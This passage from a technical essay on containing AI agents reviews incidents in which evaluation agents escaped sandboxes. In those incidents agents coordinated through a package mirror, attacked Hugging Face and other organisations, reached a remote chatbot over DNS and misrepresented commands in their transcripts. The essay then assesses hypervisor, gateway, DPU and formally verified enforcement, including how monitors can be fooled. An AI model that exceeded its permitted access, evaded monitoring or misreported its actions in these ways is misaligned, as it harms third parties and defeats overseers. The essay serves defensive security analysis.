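The mirror took requests from untrusted agents and could make outside connections. By Anderson's standard, OpenAI's trusted computing base therefore included an entire commercial package manager. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that operators should treat package mirrors and caches as security boundaries. A reviewer could have spotted the risk without knowing of any flaw, by listing every service an agent could reach and everything those services could reach.

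The environment also failed to keep agents apart. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the mirror, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents could use the main message board with only the permissions for installing packages, because the mirror was never designed to isolate its users from one another. A test with one agent in one container can't reveal this problem. A tester would have to leave a harmless marker during one run and check whether another run can read it.

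### Eight weeks of warnings

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and an agent exchanging messages through the mirror. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

Stopping would have been easiest at this point. Axelsson's base-rate problem hardly arises for a workload that has no permission to use the internet, because every outside connection from it is a violation. A rule to halt the workload after one such connection until somebody explained it would have produced few false alarms, and could have halted the workload more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would have needed a record of each run's settings, since some workloads had permission to browse.

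On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror to pass messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They needed a rule about what happens after a confirmed violation; a better detector would not have helped, because the alarm was correct and their explanation was roughly right.

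OpenAI has since adopted a rule for the most severe alerts: responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI describes this rule for alerts from monitors that read a model's written reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a network security tool. If the rule had applied, it would have required a pause, because the June alert was real. But pausing a single run would not have closed the route, because other workloads used the same mirror.

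The next signal was an outage late on 4 July, when agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working. On 5 July, responders found that the mirror had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the functions they knew to be vulnerable and brought up a rebuilt version. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July.

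The repairs had fixed the known flaw, but the mirror could still fetch from the internet and still served agents from many runs. OpenAI's timeline also lists three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror, all of which failed. Treating those failures as a passed test would have been a serious mistake, because three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation also doesn't account for an attacker's ability to learn from each attempt.

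Raftari proposes that evaluations restart only after a supervised adversarial test of the revised boundary. This rule is the most likely to have changed the outcome in July, since the agents found a new route within about a day of the restart. But the evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, and a test with only a handful might have found nothing.

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the runs. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging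 Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

No response rule could have protected Hugging Face by then, but a faster stop would have limited the damage at OpenAI. The company is now building tools to halt all runs of a given type at once. A buyer could reasonably ask for a timed drill of any such tool, because one that takes hours to work offers little protection against agents this fast.

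OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for these behaviours while studying the incident. OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate. A page is useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so decisively in June.

About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small-scale misrepresentations of which command an agent had run. OpenAI found no tampering that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Still, a tester should judge containment from logs that the agent can't write to.

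### What each repair covers

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required every workload in the research environment to use a microVM and at first denied all outbound traffic. It also cut off access to the mirror and later removed the mirror.

The microVMs address a weakness that agents exploited on 19 July, when they used a known kernel flaw to get out of a container. But microVMs would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by themselves, because requests to a permitted service leave a microVM as easily as they leave a container. Blocking outbound traffic and removing the mirror closed that route, but also stopped agents from installing packages in the usual way.

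As a less drastic, longer-term measure, OpenAI is restricting traffic to a short list of approved destinations, enforced at the sandbox and again by separate controls on the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. Two network layers help only if they don't share a weakness, and both would allow traffic to an approved service. Any remaining service therefore needs the same scrutiny that the mirror should have had.

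OpenAI concluded that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because environments change and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. The company therefore wants its own AI agents to attack the boundary continuously. The incident also suggests that a test result can go out of date when the model changes, even if the environment stays the same. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the important flaws had been in the mirror's software all along, and the agents had become capable of finding them.

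### The hundredfold finding

After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with production software and instructions instead of the sparser instructions used for research.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the number deserves little weight. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to Codex's in another, and doesn't publish the underlying rates or the number of runs.

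Even an exact figure would describe the model rather than the boundary. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have had access to the same vulnerable mirror. They might well have achieved less, because the attackers relied heavily on each other's discoveries, but one agent can be enough to find a way out. OpenAI had also deliberately removed the production safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the boundary had to hold without them.

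Better tasks would also have made agents less likely to test the boundary. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of these tasks may be impossible. A positive control for each task, like the one in SandboxEscapeBench, would also improve safety, because agents stuck on an impossible task are more likely to start probing their surroundings.

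### What other laboratories disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environment. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed had left the environment connected, so Claude reached the internet without breaking out of the environment.

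Other developers had similar incidents during tests at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had exploited a real website during a test there. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident with one of its models, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Irregular called it the same issue Anthropic had disclosed. Google confirmed to reporters that Gemini had accessed three organisations during tests at Irregular in May, but Raftari found no public technical report on the case. These disclosures shouldn't be counted as four independent failures, since at least some have the same cause.

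The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem. According to its *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The activity began on 25 July, but the alert came on 28 July, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of it.

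| Incident | State of the network boundary | Would one direct connection attempt have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Direct access blocked, but a permitted service offered a way out | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Yes |
| Gemini at Irregular | Reportedly open by mistake | Probably |
| AISI | Open on purpose | No, because the access was intended |

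For the tests at Irregular, the missing check would have taken minutes. Watching the agents would have been a very poor substitute. At Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, a trial of 100 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including an intrusion, even though the connection was open.

Searching the records afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic reported in September that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

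AISI's case required a more detailed policy because its network controls did not distinguish between downloading a tool and attacking a stranger's project. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Verifying the configuration would have caught the mistake at Irregular. The escape test might have caught OpenAI's, but only if the testers had left the package mirror running inside the outer sandbox. The mirror was the part of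 the boundary that failed in July, so testers who disconnected every permitted service for safety would have missed the flaw.

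## Enforcement from a hypervisor, a network gateway or a separate processor

OpenAI's outbound controls ran where the agents could not execute code, yet the agents got out through a package mirror that the controls permitted. Running a layer outside the agent's environment makes it much harder to tamper with, but also leaves it with less of the information needed to judge an action. How much it loses depends on where it runs.

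### A hypervisor watching a virtual machine

A hypervisor supplies everything that a virtual machine uses as hardware, so it can read the machine's memory, its processor state, and every disk block and network packet that passes through the virtual devices. In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum at Stanford proposed running an intrusion detector at this level. Detectors at the time ran either on the monitored machine, where they had a good view of it but an intruder could switch them off, or on the network, where they were harder to attack but could observe much less. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's method, which they called virtual machine introspection, was meant to keep the good view while protecting the detector from intruders. They built a prototype called Livewire.

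Memory is hard to interpret from outside the virtual machine because it has no labels. A command run inside the machine can get the names of running programs from the kernel, but a monitor outside has only several billion bytes. To rebuild the list, the monitor needs the location of the first process record in that version of the kernel, the position of the name within the record, and the place where the next record's address is stored. A kernel update can move any of these, and the monitor will then produce nonsense.

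This distance between raw data and its meaning is known as the semantic gap. Sommer and Paxson used the same phrase for the later problem of deciding whether a site forbids an unusual event. An outside monitor for agents has to work out what the raw data means and then whether the site forbids what happened.

Livewire reconstructed the guest's state using a tool for analysing crashed Linux kernels. One of its checks compared the process list reported inside the virtual machine with the list rebuilt from memory, because a mismatch suggests that a process is being hidden. But the reconstruction is only reliable if the kernel arranges its memory in the expected way. An agent that controls the guest's kernel can change that arrangement, and the monitor may then report a false state even though it is working as designed.

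The hypervisor can pause or destroy the virtual machine without the guest's cooperation, and it can refuse a packet or a disk write. Stopping one program from opening one file is harder, because the monitor has to recognize the attempt before the file opens. Kairos avoids some of this difficulty because file and network operations reach its monitor as explicit requests.

Enforcement from a hypervisor relies on the hypervisor itself, the host's kernel, the programs that imitate hardware devices, and the processor. If the hypervisor crashes, the virtual machine stops too. If only the monitor crashes, the virtual machine may keep running unmonitored unless the operator has set it to pause. An escape from the virtual machine is worse, because the agent's code then runs on the same host as the monitor.

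In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher describes telling OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape a standard virtual machine on a Linux desktop. The researcher counts three escapes, though the first crashed the host instead of working cleanly. The virtual machine's networking depended on a software library the researcher had not known was there, which shows how easily a trusted computing base can include unreviewed parts. The same model crashed the host when tested against Firecracker, but did not escape.

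One researcher ran this test on one machine. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so the set-up differs from a normal deployment. The researcher also thinks the model might have beaten Firecracker with more time. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that a purpose-built microVM is a harder target than a general-purpose virtual machine. The crashes also matter, because a host that goes down stops its monitor and every other customer's work.

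*Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor for a more demanding threat model, in which the AI may study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it. In the Trail of Bits test, the AI model read the source code of the host's kernel and virtualization software to look for flaws, which makes it hard to dismiss such concerns as science fiction. James Mickens of Harvard, one of Guillotine's designers, recalls in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that some people were still doing so a year earlier.

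### A gateway controlling egress

A gateway on the network path can record where each connection goes, when, and how much data it carries. It can also refuse a connection, cut it off or limit its volume. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple gateway can read the destination's address and usually its name, but not the request.

The gateway has to decrypt a request before it can apply rules based on the request's contents. The operator first makes the agent's environment accept the gateway's certificate. The agent then sets up an encrypted connection with the gateway, which decrypts and checks the request before sending it to its destination over a second encrypted connection.

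Decryption enlarges the trusted computing base because the gateway handles passwords and documents in readable form and has to interpret complicated input from an agent that may be hostile. OpenAI's package mirror had the same weakness. An agent gains far more by taking over such a machine than by crashing it.

A gateway that can change requests can keep credentials away from the agent. Willison (2026) describes Deno Sandbox, in which the agent's code receives only a placeholder for a secret key. A proxy substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved host. The agent therefore can't leak the real key, but it can still use it through the proxy for anything the service allows.

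A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. A computer usually looks up a destination's address through the domain name system (DNS) before connecting, and those lookups may take another path with weaker rules. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. A gateway that checks web requests but does not check DNS lookups fails Anderson's "always invoked" requirement.

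A gateway that is the only way out fails closed, because a crash blocks all outbound traffic. If the operator has added a backup route to keep services running, a crash may leave traffic unchecked. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends choosing in advance a safer state for the system to enter when a control is missing or outdated. For machinery, that state may be controlled operation, because an abrupt stop could be dangerous.

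NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes egress controls mandatory but only recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's. The guidance focuses on hidden instructions in code or documents. Prioritizing egress controls makes sense for that threat because an attacker who wants data needs a network connection more than a kernel exploit, but it makes less sense if the agent can find kernel flaws itself.

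### A permitted request that does harm

Even a gateway that decrypts all traffic can let a harmful request through. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses a gym agent whose permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

To see what each layer could do, suppose a member asks an agent for a place in a full class. The agent has a valid key for the booking service, and the policy lets it contact that service and change reservations. It cancels a stranger's reservation over an encrypted connection and takes the place.

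| Where the check runs | What it can read | Why the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The request in memory, if the monitor finds it before encryption | Nothing in memory shows who owns reservation 4182 |
| Gateway without decryption | Destination, time and size | A legitimate cancellation looks the same |
| Gateway with decryption | The cancellation, its number and the key | The key is valid and the policy permits cancellations |
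| Separate processor | The program that opened the connection, and the destination | The policy approves both |

Only the booking service has the record that shows this cancellation is wrong. The gateway could look up each reservation's owner through the service, but the operator would have to rebuild part of the booking system's logic inside the gateway and repeat the work for every other service. Issuing a key that works only for the member's own reservations would be simpler. CoSAI similarly recommends tying every action to a person, a resource and a condition as well as to a permitted service.

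A decrypting gateway could more easily have stopped the Cowork leak described earlier, an upload to an approved service under an attacker's account. It could compare the credentials in each request with those issued for the session and refuse any others. Decryption helps when the request contains the evidence of harm.

### A separate processor: BlueField and DOCA Argus

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. Traffic between the server and the network passes through it, and it can also sit between the server and its storage. NVIDIA's DPU is called BlueField, and its software, DOCA, has three security components.

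Argus, the monitor, reads selected parts of the server's memory from the card, without a sensor on the server. Like Livewire, it has to cross the semantic gap, so it identifies the server's Linux version, applies a map of that version's memory structures and reconstructs which programs are running and what they are doing. It reports ordinary activity as events and suspicious activity as alerts. The other two components do the blocking. Vault allows or refuses requests to open, read or write files on networked storage, and Flow filters network traffic, mainly by address and port.

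NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the policies BlueField enforces, even from a compromised server. It also says that Argus detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that work without a sensor, and does not slow AI workloads.

The design supports the claim about tampering. The agent's code runs on the server's processor and the security software runs on the card's, so taking over the server's kernel does not by itself give control of the card. This separates the two more strongly than a hypervisor would, because a hypervisor shares a processor with the code it confines. The operator still has to trust the card's processor, operating system and firmware, the connection between card and server, and everyone who can change the policy.

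The claim about bypassing is weaker. Vault's decisions depend partly on which program made a request, and Vault gets that information from Argus, which reads it from the server's memory. A compromised kernel can write to that memory, so it might make a forbidden request appear to come from an approved program. Vault, applying its rules correctly, would then allow the request. On many servers, the kernel also helps control which memory an attached device can read, so a buyer should ask whether a compromised server could stop Argus from reading its memory.

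Argus also assumes that containers started from the same image will behave alike. That is reasonable for a server that answers model queries all day, but a coding agent does something different with each task. NVIDIA lists the launch of a command shell as something Argus can detect, but a coding agent may open one dozens of times an hour. The operator would have to permit shells and lose that signal, or accept many false alarms.

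NVIDIA's description doesn't cover what happens when BlueField fails. Judging from the design, a dead card would presumably cut off all traffic through it, which is safe but disruptive. If only the Argus program stopped, the agent would probably keep working without a monitor, and Vault would lose the information it uses to identify programs. Vault would then either refuse everything or fall back on looser rules, depending on an important setting.

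The speed figure comes from NVIDIA. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DOCA Argus Enhances AI Security with Real-Time Threat Detection* attributes it to the company and reports no test of its own. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate. A fast alert also doesn't stop a theft. If another tool took ten minutes to notice one, a tool 1,000 times faster would take 0.6 seconds. BlueField can enforce rules on traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second, so 60 gigabytes could leave in that time. Protection against a quick theft therefore depends on the rules in Vault and Flow, which have to be right before the theft begins.

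### OpenShell and the shared kernel

NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, an open-source program that places each agent in its own sandbox. A policy engine sets what the agent may do with files, programs and the network, and a proxy blocks every outgoing connection that the policy does not permit. When it announced OpenShell in early preview, NVIDIA said that even a compromised agent cannot override the policy or leak private data.

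That holds only if the kernel is not compromised. Red Hat points out that OpenShell restricts files and system calls through the Linux kernel, and that its proxy and supervisor share this kernel with the agent. An agent that takes over the kernel could corrupt the proxy. In this arrangement OpenShell is not an outside layer, even though an agent with ordinary access rights cannot reach its policy.

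In July 2026, Red Hat published a test of the same coding agent in three set-ups: OpenShell alone, a microVM alone, and OpenShell inside a microVM. In the first attack, the testers ran a command that sends secrets to an outside address. They ran it directly instead of asking the model to, so a refusal could not affect the result. In the second, they used a known kernel flaw to try to affect other containers on the same machine. As a positive control, they also ran this attack against an unprotected container, where it worked.

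| Attack | OpenShell alone | MicroVM alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Kernel exploit | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the microVM product and develops other products jointly with NVIDIA, so it had an interest in showing that customers need both the microVM and OpenShell. The outcome was also predictable, because each attack targets something that one of the products doesn't try to prevent. The microVM leaked the secrets because nothing was filtering its traffic, and an ordinary firewall rule outside it might have worked as well as OpenShell. The test supports the need for egress control and kernel separation more than the need for these two products.

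Red Hat ran the two attacks separately, so the test doesn't cover an agent that combines them. With OpenShell inside the microVM, the proxy runs on the guest's kernel. An agent that found a flaw in that kernel could disable the proxy and send the secrets out without escaping the microVM. A gateway outside the microVM would still filter that traffic, which is a practical reason to enforce egress rules there even when a good proxy runs inside.

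NVIDIA's later advice is more careful than its product announcements. In it, NVIDIA concedes that enforcement outside the agent "is not infallible", since the policy can be wrong, and that an approved service can still move data. NVIDIA also says that security claims should state which paths they cover, what they assume and what they leave out. Under that rule, NVIDIA would have to state that OpenShell's enforcement depends on the kernel not being compromised.

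### Green's question

In a post of 30 September 2026, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asks whether sandboxing can contain rogue agents at all. Green mostly weighs other people's arguments, from two communities. Security specialists tend to see the summer's incidents as failures to take ordinary precautions, while AI safety researchers tend to see them as evidence that the models themselves are becoming harder to trust.

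The case for sandboxing is that nobody had really tried it, and that the incident is little evidence against a well-built sandbox because OpenAI didn't have one. Green notes that OpenAI rebuilt its mirror without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Joshua Saxe, formerly technical lead for AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such an incident could happen and didn't take basic measures to prevent it. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have broken out of most networks in this way.

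Ptacek commented in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, and nobody has tested the claim. The agents relied on previously unknown flaws, which patching could not have fixed. But the boundary would have been much harder to cross without the mirror, so the security specialists are probably right about this incident.

Green argues that sandboxing can fail even if no agent escapes. In test runs, agents passed messages through OpenAI's package mirror, and those messages changed what the recipients did. If people's personal agents did the same through email, Slack or shared documents, the messages could become a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, even if each agent stayed inside its sandbox and used only permitted services. According to Green, OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, though nobody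 had yet seen such a worm in the wild.

This argument is strongest for agents whose job is to read and send messages. An operator can remove almost every outside connection from a test run, but a personal assistant is of little use without email. Sandboxing may therefore be nearly sufficient for a test run but clearly insufficient for a personal assistant.

An imperfect layer could still stop a worm from spreading. If each infected agent would otherwise infect five others, blocking more than 80% of the infectious messages would make the outbreak shrink. A gateway can limit how many messages an agent sends and to whom, but recognising the infectious ones is harder. To decide whether a colleague's email contains a hostile instruction, the gateway has to judge the text, which the attacker can keep rewording.

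AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position between the two communities. It argues that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that containing more capable agents is an unsolved problem. It also expects extra money to do more good if spent on containment and monitoring than on training models to behave better. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training mainly reduces the likelihood, and sandboxing limits the damage. A sandboxed personal assistant could still do any damage its user's accounts allow, unless someone also narrows the permissions on those accounts.

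## Proof and certification in place of test scores

A test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. If a layer blocks all of 1,000 forbidden actions, then at the 95% confidence level it could still let through up to about 0.3% of similar ones, and an adaptive adversary will look for dissimilar ones. A mathematical proof can cover every possible action, including those nobody thought of. A certificate is weaker evidence than a proof. It is an independent confirmation that a product meets a written set of claims. Proofs and certificates don't need a shared benchmark, but both depend heavily on what somebody chose to specify beforehand.

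### An agent that may attempt anything

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply proof to an agent's framework, the program that carries out the actions a model chooses. They assume nothing about the model except that it gives the framework one typed action at each step. A typed action is a choice from a fixed menu, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", with the details filled in. The proof must hold for every such action. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

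Suppose an agent answers questions about a folder of documents under this policy:

- It may read files only in the folder /work.
- It may call only two tools, a search tool and a calculator.
- It may take at most 20 steps.

Moon and Varshney's policy has the same three kinds of rule. If the model requests a password file stored elsewhere, the framework must refuse, and the refusal counts as an event with no effect. This holds whether the request results from a misread task, a hidden instruction or a plan to steal the file.

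In symbols, let $s$ be the framework's state before a step, $a$ the action the model chose, $e$ the event the framework produced and $s'$ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that is true of every acceptable step. In the example, with $n(s')$ for the number of steps taken so far, it is true when $n(s') \le 20$ and one of these also holds:

$$e = \text{none}, \qquad e = \text{read}(p) \text{ with } p \text{ in /work}, \qquad e = \text{call}(t) \text{ with } t \in \{\text{search}, \text{calculator}\}$$

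The action $a$ doesn't appear in these conditions, because the policy limits what the framework does and not what the model may ask for.

The proof compares two descriptions of the framework, a simple model $M$ and a detailed one $I$. The theorem has two premises:

- **Safety of the simple model.** Every step of $M$ satisfies the policy $\Pi_M$, whatever action arrives.
- **Refinement.** $M$ and $I$ start in matching states. Whenever $I$ takes a step from a matching state, $M$ can take one with the same action, a matching event and a matching state at the end. If the step of $M$ satisfies $\Pi_M$, the step of $I$ satisfies $\Pi_I$, the same policy written for the detailed model.

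Then, for every sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ and every step $i$ of any run of $I$:

$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

The framework never produces a forbidden effect, whatever the model does. Any run of $I$ starts in a state that matches the starting state of $M$, and refinement supplies a matching step of $M$ for each step of $I$, so the same actions also form a run of $M$. Every step of that run satisfies the policy, so every step of the original run does too. The proof does not depend on how the model chose its actions, so it holds for both harmless and hostile models.

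### What Moon and Varshney verified, and the cost

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, with a menu of four types of action and two sample agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Each of the four runs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, roughly what a single escape attempt could use in the original SandboxEscapeBench tests. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's program. These figures leave out the work of designing the method, but they suggest that proofs about small frameworks now take little compute.

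An AI model that writes a specification may just describe what the code already does, which makes the proof worthless. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety properties. They also required each specification to pass three checks. Dafny had to be able to read it, and the other two checks worked like positive controls, requiring the proof to fail both when they stripped out its main content and when they planted an error.

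For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the method with the code visible, and it produced a useless rule. Their template had a list for recording tool calls, but the document agent kept its own list of documents read. Because of this mismatch, the AI model left the tool-call list empty. The rule required every tool call on the list to be permitted, so with an empty list it was automatically true. The specification still passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, but the proof established nothing about which documents the agent could read. With the code hidden, the model reused the tool-call list for documents and produced a meaningful rule. Moon and Varshney report the failure and propose a further check for empty lists.

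A rule can also be wrong without being empty. The published theorem requires every path the agent reads to start with the workspace's address. If the check only compares text, a path could start with that address and still lead outside the workspace. Other code would have to resolve each path's true location before the check, and that code would then be part of the trusted computing base.

### Effects that bypass the interface

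The theorem covers only events that the framework produces. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney have to assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through the typed interface.

This is believable for the document agent in the example, which can only choose from a short menu. It is much less believable for a coding agent, which needs a command line. Its menu would include "Run this command", and the proof could guarantee that the framework starts only approved programs. But a script started this way can open files and connections without going back to the framework. Moon and Varshney accept that if the menu includes a general-purpose shell, the guarantee only limits the agent to whatever the shell allows. The agent's code might even alter the framework if both run on the same machine, so a verified framework is not a layer outside such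 an agent.

Even if effect exclusivity holds, the proof leaves out a good deal:

- The content of permitted actions. An agent that may read customer files and send email can put a file in an email, unless the policy also restricts what emails contain.
- Mistakes in the policy. In the Cowork leak, a proof would have confirmed only that the proxy followed its list correctly.
- The services that receive permitted requests, such as OpenAI's package mirror.
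- The rest of the software, including the operating system, the Python runtime, the Dafny compiler and the code that turns the model's text into a typed action.
- The hardware, and leaks through timing.

Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. But an effect that bypassed the framework would not appear in the framework's record. Testing effect exclusivity would require monitoring from outside the framework, for example at a network gateway.

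Moon and Varshney rank their guarantee above that of a sandbox because people have only tested sandboxes, not proved them correct. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because a verified framework running on Linux depends on the same kernel. They also recommend using a sandbox. Isolation mechanisms can be proved correct too, as researchers showed in 2009.

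### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the minimum. It separates programs and controls what each can access, but leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does exactly what a formal specification describes. They also used refinement, and allowed the programs running on the kernel to behave in any way at all, including maliciously. An agent's code would be one of those programs.

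Anderson had wanted a reference monitor small enough to verify, and seL4 shows how small that was in practice:

| Part of the project | Size or effort in 2009 |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which the proof covered 7,500 |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, outside the proof |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
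| Reusable tools and methods for the proof | 9 person-years |

The count of verified lines comes from *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144, or nine out of ten of all the defects found. Most of these were simple slips, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The kernel was new and had seen little use, so a mature product would probably have fewer defects left to find.

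Changing a verified kernel can take a lot of work. One new system call took a day to build and less than a week to prove, because it only combined existing calls. A large set of new features took 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. AI-written proofs could help most with this re-verification, since an enforcement layer for agents will need frequent changes.

The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). They now show that the kernel can enforce its access rules and, on supported processors, that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they still assume that the assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct, and that any device that accesses memory directly behaves properly. NVIDIA's BlueField card, which reads the server's memory, is such a device. The proofs also don't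 cover leaks through timing.

The choice of configuration matters even more for agents. Heiser notes that the verification applies only to a single processor core, and the seL4 project lists Intel's virtualization extensions as unverified. A server that runs many agents in virtual machines would normally use several cores and, on Intel processors, those extensions. A vendor could truthfully say that such a server runs on a formally verified kernel, even though the proof doesn't cover the kernel in that configuration.

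### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Very few products come with a proof, but more have a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor supplies a security target, a document that identifies the exact product and lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's environment and the protection the product is claimed to provide. A laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. The vendor may write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

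The certificate also states an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Common Criteria (2022) defines them roughly as follows:

| Level | Notable evidence | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests and a search for publicly known flaws | Not specified |
| EAL2 and EAL3 | The developer's design information and test results | Basic |
| EAL4 | Part of the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
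| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | A formal presentation of the high-level design, and confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

The evaluation assurance level measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the vendor's claims, which may be modest. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* notes that a product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure. In practice, only products with a very narrow function reach EAL7.

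One of them is the data diode, a network device that lets data travel in only one direction. In *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (2023), van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, who work for the manufacturer, Fox Crypto, describe a diode certified at an augmented EAL7. On the side facing the receiving network, the device has a light source but no light detector, so no signal can come back. It contains no software, memory or settings. The certificate covers two models that differ only in speed.

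Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh assume that the two networks have no other connection except further diodes pointing the same way, that the site physically protects the device, and that nobody on the receiving network can control the device's power supply, because switching it on and off could send a signal.

With an agent on the receiving side, a diode would be a very strong barrier. If OpenAI's package mirror had received its packages through a diode and had no other connection, an agent that took over the mirror could not have used it to reach Hugging Face. But the mirror could not have requested packages either, so somebody would have had to choose them in advance. The agent's finished work would also need another way out, and even a second diode pointing the other way would violate the first assumption.

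Other diodes rely on software. OPSWAT (2024) limited the evaluation of its optical diode to the two modules that send and receive data. The evaluation excluded the product's web interface and configuration database.

### One version in one configuration

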